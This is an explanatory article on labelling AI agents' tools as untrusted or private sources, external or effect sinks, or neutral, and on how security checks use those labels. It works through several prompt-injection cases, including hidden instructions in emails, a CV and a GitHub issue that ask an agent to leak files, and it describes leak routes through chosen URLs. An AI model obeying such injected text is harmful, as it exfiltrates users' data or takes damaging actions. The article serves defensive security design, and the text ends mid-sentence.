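# Classifying AI agents' tools as sources, sinks or neutral, and keeping the classification current

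## What makes an agent's tool a source, a sink or neutral?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function, such as one that reads email, searches the web or runs a command. Security engineers label tools by the part each could play in an attack. A source brings in data that an outsider may have written, or data that outsiders should not see. A sink sends data out or changes something. A neutral tool does none of these things.

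The labels matter mostly when an agent's tools are considered together. An agent that can read email but cannot act on it can at worst mislead its user. If it can also send email, a stranger who writes to the mailbox may be able to make it forward the user's correspondence. A security check that uses the labels can block that combination or require a person's approval. The terms come from taint analysis, an established method for finding flaws in ordinary programs, and they fit agents only partly.

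### How an agent runs

Krishnegowda (2026), in *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection*, describes an inbox assistant with two tools, `read_email` and `send_email`. A third tool, `format_date`, makes it a small example with every kind of label in it. The model has roughly this information about them:

| Name | Description | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Fetches the text of one email | message identifier |
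| `send_email` | Sends an email in the user's name | recipient, subject, body |
| `format_date` | Rewrites a date in another format | date, format |

According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a developer defines a tool with a name, a plain-text description, a schema (a formal list of the inputs and their types) and, optionally, example inputs. Anthropic's software then writes these definitions, but not the function's code, into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. The model therefore chooses a tool such as `format_date` based on its description, regardless of what the function actually does.

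According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, when the model calls one of the developer's own tools, it returns a request containing the tool's name and inputs, and the developer's application runs the code. The application can therefore check the request before acting on it. Some other tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's machines instead.

OpenAI's *Running agents* sets out the loop that surrounds all this:

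1. Call the model with the prepared input.
2. Inspect the output.
3. If it contains tool calls, execute them and go round again.
4. If it hands the task to another specialised agent, switch to that agent.
5. If it is a final answer with no tool work left, return it.

Suppose a user tells the inbox assistant to read the latest message from a supplier and confirm the delivery date. The model requests `read_email`, and the application fetches the message and adds its text to the conversation. The model next requests `format_date`, then `send_email` with a reply it has written, and finally reports to the user.

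*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) formalizes this by treating an execution as a numbered series of steps. Step $i$ consists of the tool the agent called ($tool_i$), the inputs it passed ($args_i$) and the result it got back ($result_i$). The context at step $i$ is all the earlier inputs, outputs and model reasoning, joined together. When the model writes the arguments for `send_email`, the user's request and the supplier's message are therefore parts of one long text.

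### Frameworks, hosts and tool servers

Developers usually get the loop from a framework, a software library for building agents, such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK. They give the framework a list of tools when they create the agent. In the simplest case the tools are functions in the same program, so anyone who has the code can see all of them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which separate programs called tool servers offer tools to agents, complicates this. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, the host (the application that runs the agent) creates one client (a connecting component) for each server, keeps the full conversation, and enforces the security policies. A client sends a `tools/list` request to get a server's tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to use a tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced a version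 dated 28 July 2026 that removes sessions, so each request stands alone.

Servers are isolated from one another by design, so a server that offers `read_email` cannot detect that another server connected to the same host offers `send_email`. Only the host, or a proxy that gathers the tools of several servers, has the full list of tools, so a check on combinations belongs there.

According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, a server may publish annotations describing how a tool behaves, but clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. Tool names need only be unique within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. A label therefore has to specify both the tool and its server.

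### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agents' tools need these labels because of prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) traces the attack to developers who join their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then rely on a boundary between the two that the model does not enforce. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that procedure separates instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something it will later process, such as a CV with a hidden line telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

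Attackers already send emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed phishing messages that combined such instructions with the usual lure for the human reader. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

How often the trick works depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, and the organisers call their rates an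 upper bound for single-turn attacks. Still, at 0.5% an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average for one success, and sending 200 emails is easy. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 19 models, counts an average of 19.6% of attack runs as compromised when a language model judges them and 15.4% under a simpler automatic test. Its attacks and models differ from the competition's, so the higher figures don't show that agents have become easier to fool. Either set of figures is enough to rule out relying on the model alone to refuse.

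Security engineers call the underlying problem "the confused deputy." A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for their debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

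Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user's, and could not mark which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was to make the program designate the specific authority for each operation. The inbox assistant is in a similar position, with the user's authority to send mail and a stranger's text in its context, but the remedy is harder to apply there. David C argues that an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired while a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should constrain what the system can do with safeguards that do not depend on the model. David C also cites a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant should not have access to the user's `send_email` while it processes a stranger's message. To apply the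 rule, a designer has to know which tools bring in a stranger's text and which ones confer a privilege.

### Taint analysis, and the missing line of code

Taint analysis deals with the same two ends of the problem in ordinary software. A typical case, adapted here from GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, is a web page that looks up a user in a database:

```
name  = request.GET["name"]                               # source
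query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name
cursor.execute(query)                                     # sink
```

The visitor controls `name`. If the visitor types SQL, the database's command language, instead of a name, the database executes it, which might delete a table. An analyser finds this flaw without running the program. It marks the value from the web request as tainted, carries the mark to `query` because the second line builds `query` from `name`, and raises an alarm when the marked value reaches `execute`. Passing `name` to the database separately, as a parameter, fixes the flaw because the database then never reads it as a command.

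Each link in that chain is a line of code with a fixed effect. The inbox assistant has no such chain. As Krishnegowda points out, the program does not contain `send_email(read_email(id))` anywhere. The two functions are separate entries in a list, and the model decides at run time whether to call them, in what order and with what arguments.

*Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard for an analyser to treat the model as just another function on the path. To follow data through a function it cannot see into, an analyser needs a summary of how the outputs depend on the inputs. A language model has no fixed summary, because the same input may come back word for word, paraphrased, reduced to a yes or no, turned into code, or not at all, depending on the rest of the prompt. The analyser must then assume either that all taint passes through, and raise false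 alarms, or that none does, and miss attacks.

Cai and colleagues describe flows that are even harder to trace. A poisoned search result can change which tool the agent calls without any of the result's text appearing in the call. An agent can also save a note to its memory in one session and act on it in another session days later, after the first session's log has ended.

So a check has to infer the link. Krishnegowda's analyser, agentic-guard, treats the model as a connection from every source to every sink in the same agent's tool list. It reports a problem if the list contains both `read_email` and `send_email` with no human approval between them. This will flag many agents in which nothing bad ever happens, since an inbox assistant is meant to read and send mail. Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, instead searches the log of a finished run for evidence that a source influenced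 a sink. Both systems depend on someone's list of which tools are sources and which are sinks, so if `send_email` is missing from the list, neither will report the agent's use of it.

### The definitions

Cai and colleagues define a source as "any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content", such as `web_search`, `read_email` or `memory_retrieve`. A sink is "any tool whose invocation may cause a security-relevant ...", such as `send_email`, `execute_code` or `http_post`. A policy is a pair of sets, $S^+$ for the sources and $S^-$ for the sinks. A call to a tool in $S^+$ counts as a source event, and a call to a tool in $S^-$ counts as a sink event.

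Both definitions use the word "may", so a tool's label depends on what could happen when an agent calls it. `read_email` is a source even though most emails contain no attack, because one could. A tool can be both a source and a sink, because the source definition concerns what a call returns and the sink definition concerns what it sets off.

What the definition of a source leaves out is secrecy. A tool that reads the company's payroll may return nothing that an attacker wrote, yet its output is just what an attacker would like to have. Cai and colleagues run into this themselves: in one of their worked examples the content that travels from source to sink is a confidential financial forecast, and the harm lies in its disclosure. It helps to split each label in two:

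- An **untrusted source** is a tool whose output may contain text written by an attacker.
- A **private source** is a tool whose output may contain confidential data.
- An **external sink** can carry data to someone outside the trusted boundary, meaning the people and systems allowed to have it.
- An **effect sink** changes something of consequence, such as files, money or running code.

An effect sink can do damage without sending anything. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a malicious email is meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. Finer schemes add grades of privilege or reversibility, but these four roles are enough to label the inbox assistant's tools.

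Taint connects the roles. It is a mark on a piece of data or a whole session, recording that a source supplied or influenced it. In Cai and colleagues' version, the mark identifies the source event and includes a confidence score between 0 and 1.

### Labelling the inbox assistant

`read_email` is an untrusted source, because anyone who knows the address can put text in the mailbox. It is also a private source, because the mailbox holds the user's correspondence. One call can therefore return both an attacker's instructions and the material the attacker wants.

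`send_email` is an external sink because it accepts any address as the recipient. If the developer restricted it to sending to the user's own mailbox, it would no longer be an external sink, even if its name stayed the same.

`format_date` is neutral because it computes its output only from its input and changes nothing. It does not filter that input, however. If the model passes it a string from a malicious email and the function returns the string in an error message, the text is still malicious and should keep any taint.

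Neutral in this sense is a finding, and somebody has to have made it. A tool that nobody has examined is unknown. Ordinary taint analysis offers a precedent for keeping the two apart. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin*, part of the documentation for the code analyser CodeQL, provides a separate kind of entry for neutral methods. Its example is the method that returns the current time, and the entry has a field for its origin, here `manual`. A method that nobody has looked at simply has no entry. (CodeQL's "neutral" is a stronger statement than the one about `format_date`, since it means that no data flows through the method at all.)

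A check that treats unknown tools as neutral can miss a sink without any warning. Agentic-guard matches tools against its list by name and description, and Krishnegowda gives the example of a tool called `process()` whose code sends email, which makes it a sink. Nothing in the name matches a known sink, so the analyser should class the tool as unknown. Instead it raises no alarm, the same result it gives for `format_date`, which really is neutral.

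## Are three labels enough?

Three labels are not enough if each tool can have only one. Many common tools are both sources and sinks. Others change roles depending on what the agent passes to them, what they return, or how a developer set them up. Five tools illustrate these problems: `run_shell`, which runs commands on a computer; `fetch_url`, which retrieves a web page; `web_search`; a memory tool, which writes notes and reads them later; and `list_issues`, which reads bug reports and requests that people file with a software project.

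### Five difficult tools

`run_shell` can fill all four roles. One command might download a stranger's web page, read a confidential file, and upload or delete it, while another only prints the date. A check that reads the command often can't tell these apart. According to *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), even a simple-looking command can have unpredictable effects, because it may load scripts or start other programs, and the outcome depends on the machine.

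Flowsh, a shell for agents, observes commands as they run. It records the files a command opens and the servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes, and can then discard them. Flowsh cannot undo a network request once a server has received it, so it checks each request before sending it. It counts a file as read if the command opens it, so it will treat some harmless commands as riskier than they are.

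`fetch_url` can act as a sink as well as an untrusted source. It brings in text, but the agent chooses the address, which can contain data that whoever runs the server can then read. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image can leak data in the same way, as can a link that the user clicks. Kim and colleagues count even a read-only web request as an effect. They cite some OpenAI agents that had read-only access to the web, yet managed to edit a public wiki and exchange messages with other agents.

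A developer can narrow this role. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guideline for agents, suggests that a travel assistant should visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. That makes `fetch_url` nearly a pure source, but the choice among permitted addresses can still leak information. If an attacker can see which of 1,024 permitted pages the agent requests, each request conveys up to $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. A random ten-character password holds about 66 bits, so seven requests could leak it.

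`web_search` also sends out its query, but always to the same search company, so an attacker would normally need access to that company's records to read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions a less direct route: a public web search may have effects that outsiders can observe, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics. Whether `web_search` is an external sink depends mainly on whether the search company is inside the trusted boundary. An organisation with a suitable contract might decide that it is, but for everyone else `web_search` is an external sink. For read-only tools of this kind, Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests allowing a call only when all its arguments are public. The agent could then search for a museum's opening hours but not for a sentence from a confidential design document.

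The name "search" is little help in classifying a tool. Costa and colleagues contrast web search, whose results are public and untrusted, with a search of a corporate database, whose results are confidential and trusted.

A memory tool can act as a sink when the agent writes to it and as a source when the agent reads from it later. Writing a note looks harmless because it sends nothing outside, but reading it later returns whatever was stored, which may include a stranger's instructions. Published schemes differ on how to label the write. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) lists memory writers among the sinks. Cai and colleagues have no memory category in their catalogue of sinks and list `store_in_memory` as a source, alongside `memory_recall`. Meta's guideline restricts agents that can "change state", and the security blog mbgsec (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether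 that includes changing the agent's own notes.

A tool that writes notes to memory should probably count as a sink whenever a later session can read the note and act on it. But many useful sessions read something from outside, and a check that stopped all of them from writing notes would make memory nearly useless. The alternative is to store a label with each note. *MemLineage* (2026) uses three grades: trusted for what the user wrote or authorised, semi-trusted for results from audited tools, and external for web pages and other outside text. When the model derives a new entry from old ones, the new entry's label depends on theirs.

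A system that loses these labels between sessions can miss flows that continue from one session into the next. Cai and colleagues' benchmark includes 30 cases in which content passes from one session or agent to another. Their own system, which saves the labels, found 28. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, found 5 because its labels disappeared when the first session ended. The size of this gap is less informative than its cause, because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that their system handles.

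`list_issues` returns different kinds of data depending on the repository, and GitHub's tool server can attach a label to each result. According to *Package ifc*, the documentation of the labelling code, issues from public repositories are public and issues from private ones are private, but both are untrusted because attackers can influence the text of an issue. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the labels, describes issues from private repositories as trusted, presumably because only collaborators can write there. *Package ifc* gives the same reason for trusting files in private repositories. But a collaborator may paste a customer's message into an issue, so "untrusted" is the safer label.

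A search can also return issues from several repositories. *Package ifc* gives the whole result one label, which is private if any of the repositories is private. Once the issues are together in the agent's context, the model can copy any of them anywhere, so a "public" label on one item would give a false sense of security.

### Roles as a set

A tool should therefore have a set of roles, with any combination allowed. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the manual for a scanner of MCP tools, supports this, noting that a single tool may expose untrusted content, expose private data and send data out. Four roles (untrusted source, private source, external sink and effect sink) give $2^4 = 16$ possible sets. A neutral tool has the empty set, whereas an unknown tool has not been assigned a set yet.

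A set for each tool still can't separate the shell command that prints the date from the one that deletes a file. Strictly speaking, roles belong to calls. Write $R(t, a, r, d)$ for the roles of a call to tool $t$ with arguments $a$ and returned data $r$ in deployment $d$, where the deployment includes the tool's settings, the trusted boundary and anything already in memory. A fixed label for the tool has to cover every call that the deployment permits:

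$$R(t, d) = \bigcup_{a,\,r} R(t, a, r, d)$$

If a developer rules out every call that has a certain role, the union no longer includes that role. In the hypothetical email assistant in Meta's guideline, the mail-reading tool is no longer an untrusted source if the assistant processes only mail from trustworthy senders. Limiting new mail to trusted recipients removes the external-sink role from the mail-sending tool, as it would for the inbox assistant's `send_email`. A labeller who sees only the functions' names and descriptions can't tell whether either limit is in place.

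The host can wait for a tool's result before deciding whether the data is private, as GitHub's labels require. But it has to decide whether a call acts as a sink before the call runs, using the call's arguments, unless it can hold back the effects as Flowsh does with files.

The most important of these is the destination. In *Agent libOS* (2026), rules attach to the destination rather than the tool. A call with several recipients must declare all of them, and a destination with no rule counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues go further and label each argument separately. Their policy for `send_message` can require that the recipient come from a trusted context while allowing the message text to depend on a web search. A stranger's page may then influence the message text but not who receives it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) similarly argues that a tool analysing an agent's source code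 needs to know more than whether an operation is sensitive. It also needs to know where the operation's inputs came from, what privileges it has, what it does outside the program, and whether a guard, such as a list of permitted recipients, protects it.

### Four schemes on the same tools

Most published schemes are simpler than this. Krishnegowda's analyser, agentic-guard, sorts tools into sources, sinks and neutral ones, and adds grades. It gives `send_email` a privilege of 2 and marks it as irreversible, and it gives `read_email` a privilege of 1 and marks its output as untrusted. According to its project page, the severity of a finding depends on the sink's privilege, the sink's reversibility and how trustworthy the source is. Web search with a shell is rated critical, an email reader with an email sender is high, and web search with a file writer is medium.

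Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into stealing its user's data. The scheme has become popular. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorted 12,230 MCP tools by nearly the same three capabilities. Thoughtworks, the technology consultancy that published *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), was still using the trifecta in an April 2026 update and reported similar dangers in agent skills, which are packaged capabilities that people add to an agent.

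Kellogg (2025), in *MCP Colors*, reduces three properties to two colours, leaving out private data because the agents in question always handle it. Red tools bring in untrusted content and blue tools perform critical actions. Willison (2025), in a short post also titled *MCP Colors*, describes a critical action as "something you would not want an attacker to be able to trigger". An agent may have red tools or blue tools but not both.

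Costa and colleagues label data instead of tools. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or secret. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so combining untrusted, public web text with a trusted, secret report produces untrusted, secret data. A separate policy for each tool then determines which data may reach it, based on the labels.

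The table below applies each scheme's definitions to the five tools. Krishnegowda treats the shell as a sink, and Kellogg colours Google search red. The other entries are inferences from the definitions, and another labeller might dispute some of them.

| Tool | Source, sink or neutral, with grades | Lethal trifecta | MCP Colors | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_shell` | Sink, high privilege, irreversible | All three | Red and blue | Output combines the labels of everything the command read |
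| `fetch_url` | Source, untrusted | Untrusted content, external communication | Red; also blue if the labeller considers the address | Output untrusted and public |
| `web_search` | Source, untrusted | Untrusted content, external communication | Red | Output untrusted and public |
| Memory, writing | Sink, low privilege, reversible | None | Neither | Note keeps the label of its content |
| Memory, reading | Source, untrusted | Untrusted content, private data | Red | Output has the label stored with the note |
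| `list_issues` | Source, untrusted | Untrusted content; also private data for a private repository | Red | Untrusted; public or private by repository |
| What the scheme loses | Second roles, secrecy | Damage without a leak, severity | Secrecy, severity | What a tool does, which needs a separate policy |

Some of these losses would change a check's result. For example, if an agent's only tool is `run_shell` and that tool is labeled only as a sink, a rule that flags agents with both a source and a sink won't flag this one. Yet the shell can also download a stranger's text, and the agent can act on that text with its next command.

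An agent that reads public issues and can delete files has only one part of the trifecta, untrusted content. It can't leak secrets, but an attacker could make it delete the files. Invariant Labs uses a separate pattern for each risk. A data leak requires an untrusted source, a private source and a public sink, while destruction requires only an untrusted source and a destructive tool.

Meta's guideline broadens the trifecta instead. The third property becomes "change state or communicate externally", and the second covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent may have any two of the three properties without supervision. The rule therefore requires supervision for the file deleter only if the labeller counts the files as a sensitive system. Otherwise the agent has only two properties, untrusted input and the ability to change state, and may run unsupervised.

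MCP Colors has the opposite fault of being too strict for agents that handle no secrets. An agent that reads issues from public repositories and posts public comments has a red tool and, arguably, a blue one, so the rule forbids it. Microsoft's labels let the same agent work without interruption because it has no private data to reveal. The MCP Colors rule also excludes every agent with a shell, since `run_shell` is both red and blue. Kellogg discusses "de-coloring" a tool, for instance by having people review the text it brings in, but leaves open how much review is enough.

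However, the colours cover a case that stricter definitions miss, which Kellogg illustrates with an email to the company's chief executive. The chief executive is allowed to see the information, so there is no leak, and sending an email hardly counts as changing the state of a system. But sending the wrong email, or fifty of them, could be very embarrassing. Under the four roles, sending such an email counts as an effect sink only if "something of consequence" includes embarrassment, which it probably should.

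### Which extra labels are worth having

An extra label is useful only if it changes what a check does. Distinguishing private sources from untrusted ones often does. *Package ifc* labels a list of an organisation's team members as private but trusted, because GitHub maintains it and outsiders can't write in it. An agent that can read this list and send email runs no risk of prompt injection from the list, so a check aimed at hijacking can let it proceed. A check aimed at secrecy must still examine the email's recipients. Entries in GitHub's public database of security advisories have the opposite labels, public and untrusted, and calling the tools that read the list and the entries "sources" would hide this difference.

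The type of sink determines how many other tools a check has to look for. An external sink can leak secrets only if the agent also has a private source, but an effect sink can do damage without one.

Privilege and reversibility affect only what happens after a check has found a dangerous combination, not whether one exists. A developer can set agentic-guard to fail a software build on findings of high severity or above. The build then stops for an agent that reads and sends email, but continues for one that searches the web and writes files.

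A list of permitted readers refines "private" still further. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering unread mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to Alex too. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes may go only to people who could read both:

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

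So the agent must ask Alex before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on the original message, the agent could reply without asking. No attacker is involved here either, but with a plain "private" label the agent would treat both situations the same way and get one of them wrong.

Numerical levels are harder to justify. A colleague of Kellogg's proposed grading red and blue from 1 to 5, with thresholds that each user can set. That would keep the label separate from how much risk the user accepts, and would allow partial trust in a document. But the difference between a 3 and a 4 matters only to a user whose threshold lies between them, and somebody has to choose a grade for every tool. GitHub's scale is less subjective. Its automated workflows can require content to have a minimum integrity of `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` or `none`, and the default is `approved` for public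 repositories and `none` for private ones.

Each added judgement also gives labellers another chance to disagree. If two people agree on any single yes-or-no question 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every answer about 90% of the time with two questions and about 81% of the time with four. The true figures depend on the tools and the instructions, but experts already differ over the tools in this section. Cai and colleagues would label a memory write differently from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, and Microsoft and *Package ifc* describe private issues differently, although both are describing GitHub's server.

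Not all finer labels have this drawback, because software can supply some of them. GitHub's server can look up whether a repository is private, and software can also look up who is in a chat channel. In Flowsh, people set default labels for files and servers, and the system works out most of the detail from what each command accesses.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox (an enclosed environment with fixed access rules) that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-type tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. A developer who cares mostly about finished work may therefore prefer the sandbox, even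 with many more approvals.

It would be sensible for people to answer four yes-or-no questions about each tool, one per role, and for software to fill in facts about each call, such as the recipients and the repository's visibility. These facts help most with tools such as `run_shell`, whose fixed label covers all four roles, and add nothing for a tool that does the same thing every time. A severity grade is worth adding for sinks if some findings will lead to a block and others only to a warning.

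### When a tool can be called neutral

A tool is neutral if the answer to all four questions is no for every call that the deployment permits. A unit converter that runs on the host and contacts nobody is clearly neutral. A tool that reads a folder of the developer's public documentation is too, provided that only trusted staff can edit the folder. If the developer starts accepting corrections from the public, the tool becomes an untrusted source even though its code hasn't changed.

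A weaker test is sometimes enough to allow a call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) always permits calls that are not consequential. Microsoft suggests unconditionally allowing tools whose MCP annotations describe them as read-only and limited to a closed set of data. These are reasonable rules for deciding whether to run a call, but they don't show that the tool is neutral, because the result can affect which later calls are safe. A payroll lookup is read-only and limited to the company's own records. The agent can run it freely, but its context then contains salaries, and a later call to `fetch_url` could leak them.

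Reading the agent's own memory can also bring an attacker's text into a session that has never accessed the web, if an earlier session saved a note from a malicious web page. A labeller might well call the memory tool neutral, because reading memory changes nothing and contacts nobody.

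## How does a security check use the labels?

A check can use the labels before a developer deploys the agent, during a session, each time a piece of data moves, or after the run is over. A check before deployment can examine only the agent's code, while one after the run can examine the whole log but is too late to stop anything.

In the delivery-date task, the inbox assistant calls `read_email`, `format_date` and `send_email`. The supplier's message may contain only a date, or it may also tell the agent to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. Ideally, a check would allow the reply in the harmless case and block the forwarding in the hostile one.

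### Before deployment

Krishnegowda's agentic-guard parses a project's Python files without executing them. It reduces each agent, whichever supported framework it uses, to a list of labelled tools and approval gates (points where a call waits for a person's decision). Its rule IG001 then does roughly this:

```
for each agent:
    for each tool src labelled as an untrusted source:
        for each tool snk labelled as a privileged sink:
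            if no approval gate covers snk:
                report IG001 (src, snk, severity)
```

The inbox assistant has one source, `read_email`, and one sink, `send_email`, with no gate, so the rule reports the pair. `format_date` is neutral, so it doesn't affect the result. The rule is applied before any messages exist, so it can't distinguish the harmless message from the hostile one.

The project page for *agentic-guard* describes the severity of a finding as a product:

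$$\text{severity} = \text{privilege of sink} \times \text{reversibility of sink} \times \text{trust in source}$$

The page gives no numbers for these factors, so the formula is more useful for understanding the ranking than for calculating severity. An irreversible sink and an untrusted source presumably both raise the result, which would explain the inbox assistant's "high" rating. When two findings share a source, as when web search is paired with a shell or with a file writer, the difference in severity comes entirely from the sink.

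The report on the inbox assistant suggests requiring a person's approval before `send_email` runs, which takes one setting in LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK. Krishnegowda treats this approval gate as equivalent to a sanitiser, which in ordinary taint analysis is code that breaks the path from source to sink by making tainted data safe. The gate is weaker than a sanitiser, because a person who approves forty routine replies a day may approve the next one without reading it.

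Krishnegowda also suggests splitting the agent into two that share no context, one that reads mail and one that sends it. This works only while they stay separate. If the reading agent passes a summary to the sending agent, the summary can contain the stranger's instructions, and a rule that checks one agent's tool list at a time will flag neither agent.

Nobody has published how often IG001 is right. According to the project page, a scan of about 3,000 files and notebook cells from nine open-source projects found 22 risky patterns, all in example and tutorial code. But the recurring patterns that Krishnegowda describes fall under a different rule, which looks for system prompts that a program assembles at run time. Krishnegowda plans to measure precision and recall in a later version.

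Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, announced a more general method called toxic flow analysis. Its starting point is that a model may combine its tools in any way, so a safety analysis has to consider every subset of them. Three tools have $2^3 = 8$ subsets, and forty have more than a trillion. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the method in two steps:

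1. Build a graph of the sequences in which the agent could call its tools. Record for each tool how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could carry data out.
2. Find the sequences that would break security, and score them.

The labels limit how many tool combinations a security check must examine. Suppose an agent with forty tools has ten untrusted sources, five private sources and four public sinks. Invariant Labs' data-leak pattern requires one of each, so there are at most $10 \times 5 \times 4 = 200$ combinations to examine. The inbox assistant matches the pattern with only two tools, because `read_email` fills both source roles.

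Snyk found all three roles in an agent running in the code editor Cursor. The agent could read tickets that anyone could submit, read local files that might contain passwords, and make web requests. If the agent had no access to private files, the data-leak pattern would not apply, but IG001 would probably still report the tickets and the web requests.

If an agent can call any tool at any time, every order is possible, and the graph adds no information beyond a list of roles. The graph helps when the developer's program fixes the order, for instance by always sending a report before opening the mailbox. Invariant Labs can also add records of what the agent did in use. Those records help in deciding which findings to fix first, but they're weak evidence that a sequence is safe, because an attacker tries to cause a sequence that doesn't normally happen. Neither announcement explains how the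 scores are calculated. Thoughtworks considers toxic flow analysis a primary technique for examining agents, but still rated it only "Assess" in April 2026.

### During a session

A check that runs during the session can take account of what the agent has done so far. The simplest version keeps two bits, both false at the start. `U` means the agent has read untrusted content during the session, and `P` means it has read private data.

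```
before each call to tool t:
    if t is an external sink and U and P:   stop and ask
    if t is an effect sink and U:           stop and ask
after each call to tool t:
    if t is an untrusted source:   U = true
    if t is a private source:      P = true
```

For the supplier's message, the three calls go as follows:

| Call | Test before the call | `U` and `P` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Not a sink, so it runs | Both true |
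| `format_date` | Not a sink, so it runs | Both true |
| `send_email` | External sink, and both bits are true: stop and ask | Both true |

The check stops this reply even though the user asked for it. It would stop the forwarding of the invoices at the same point. The check can't distinguish the two runs because the bits record only that the agent has read the mailbox, not what the message contained.

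This check improves on a permanent gate in sessions where the agent sends something without reading anything first. If the user only wants to tell a colleague that they're running late, both bits are still false, so the email goes out without the interruption a permanent gate would cause. But a bit can't safely be reset to false while the text that set it remains in the context, so a long session tends to end up with both bits set and every external sink blocked until the user starts a new session.

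A single call to a tool with several roles, such as `run_shell`, can act as both sources and the sink, and both source bits may be false when the check runs. The check should therefore count the tool's own source roles before the call as well as after it.

In a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, 76SlashDolphin (2025) announced a gateway that applies this idea to tool servers. The agent connects to the gateway instead of to each server. The gateway classifies every tool by whether it involves private data, untrusted content or external communication. When a call would combine all three in one session, the gateway blocks that call and has the model show a warning. Going by this description, the blocked call might be a read. For example, an agent that has already loaded a web page and sent a message could no longer open a private file. The two-bit check above would let it open the file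 and block only the next message.

### On each piece of data

Costa and colleagues' FIDES labels each result instead of the whole session. Microsoft has added a version to its Agent Framework, a library for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. Its worked example is an agent that sorts the issues in a GitHub repository and has tools for reading issues, reading files, posting comments and writing files. A stranger opens a public issue containing a hidden instruction to post a private file as a comment. Suppose the model is completely fooled:

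| Call | Label of the result | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| `read_file` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| `post_comment` | None | Unchanged | Stopped, because it accepts only public context |

After two calls the context is both untrusted and private. The check allows the file read, which does no harm in itself, but stops the comment, which would have published the secret. If the issue had contained an instruction to overwrite a file instead, the check would have stopped that too, because the developer has disallowed `write_file` in an untrusted context. The developer can choose whether the check blocks a violating call or prompts the user. A third setting only records what the check would have blocked, so the developer can count false alarms before turning on enforcement.

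So far this is session taint with finer labels. Microsoft lists the same drawback, that once an untrusted issue is in the context, the rest of the run is untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping the text out of the context. By default, Microsoft's version replaces an untrusted result with a reference, such as `var_1`, and stores the text elsewhere. The main model can pass the reference to other tools without reading the text. If the text needs to be read, a second model reads it without tools or access to the rest of the conversation.

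The inbox assistant could then handle the supplier's message like this:

1. The main model calls `read_email`. FIDES stores the message and returns a reference.
2. The main model asks the second model for the delivery date in that message, and gets back another reference.
3. It passes this reference to `format_date`.
4. It calls `send_email` with the supplier's address, which the user gave it, and a body that includes the formatted date.

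Before the last step, FIDES can apply two policies. The policy for consequential actions requires the choice of tool and all its arguments to be trusted:

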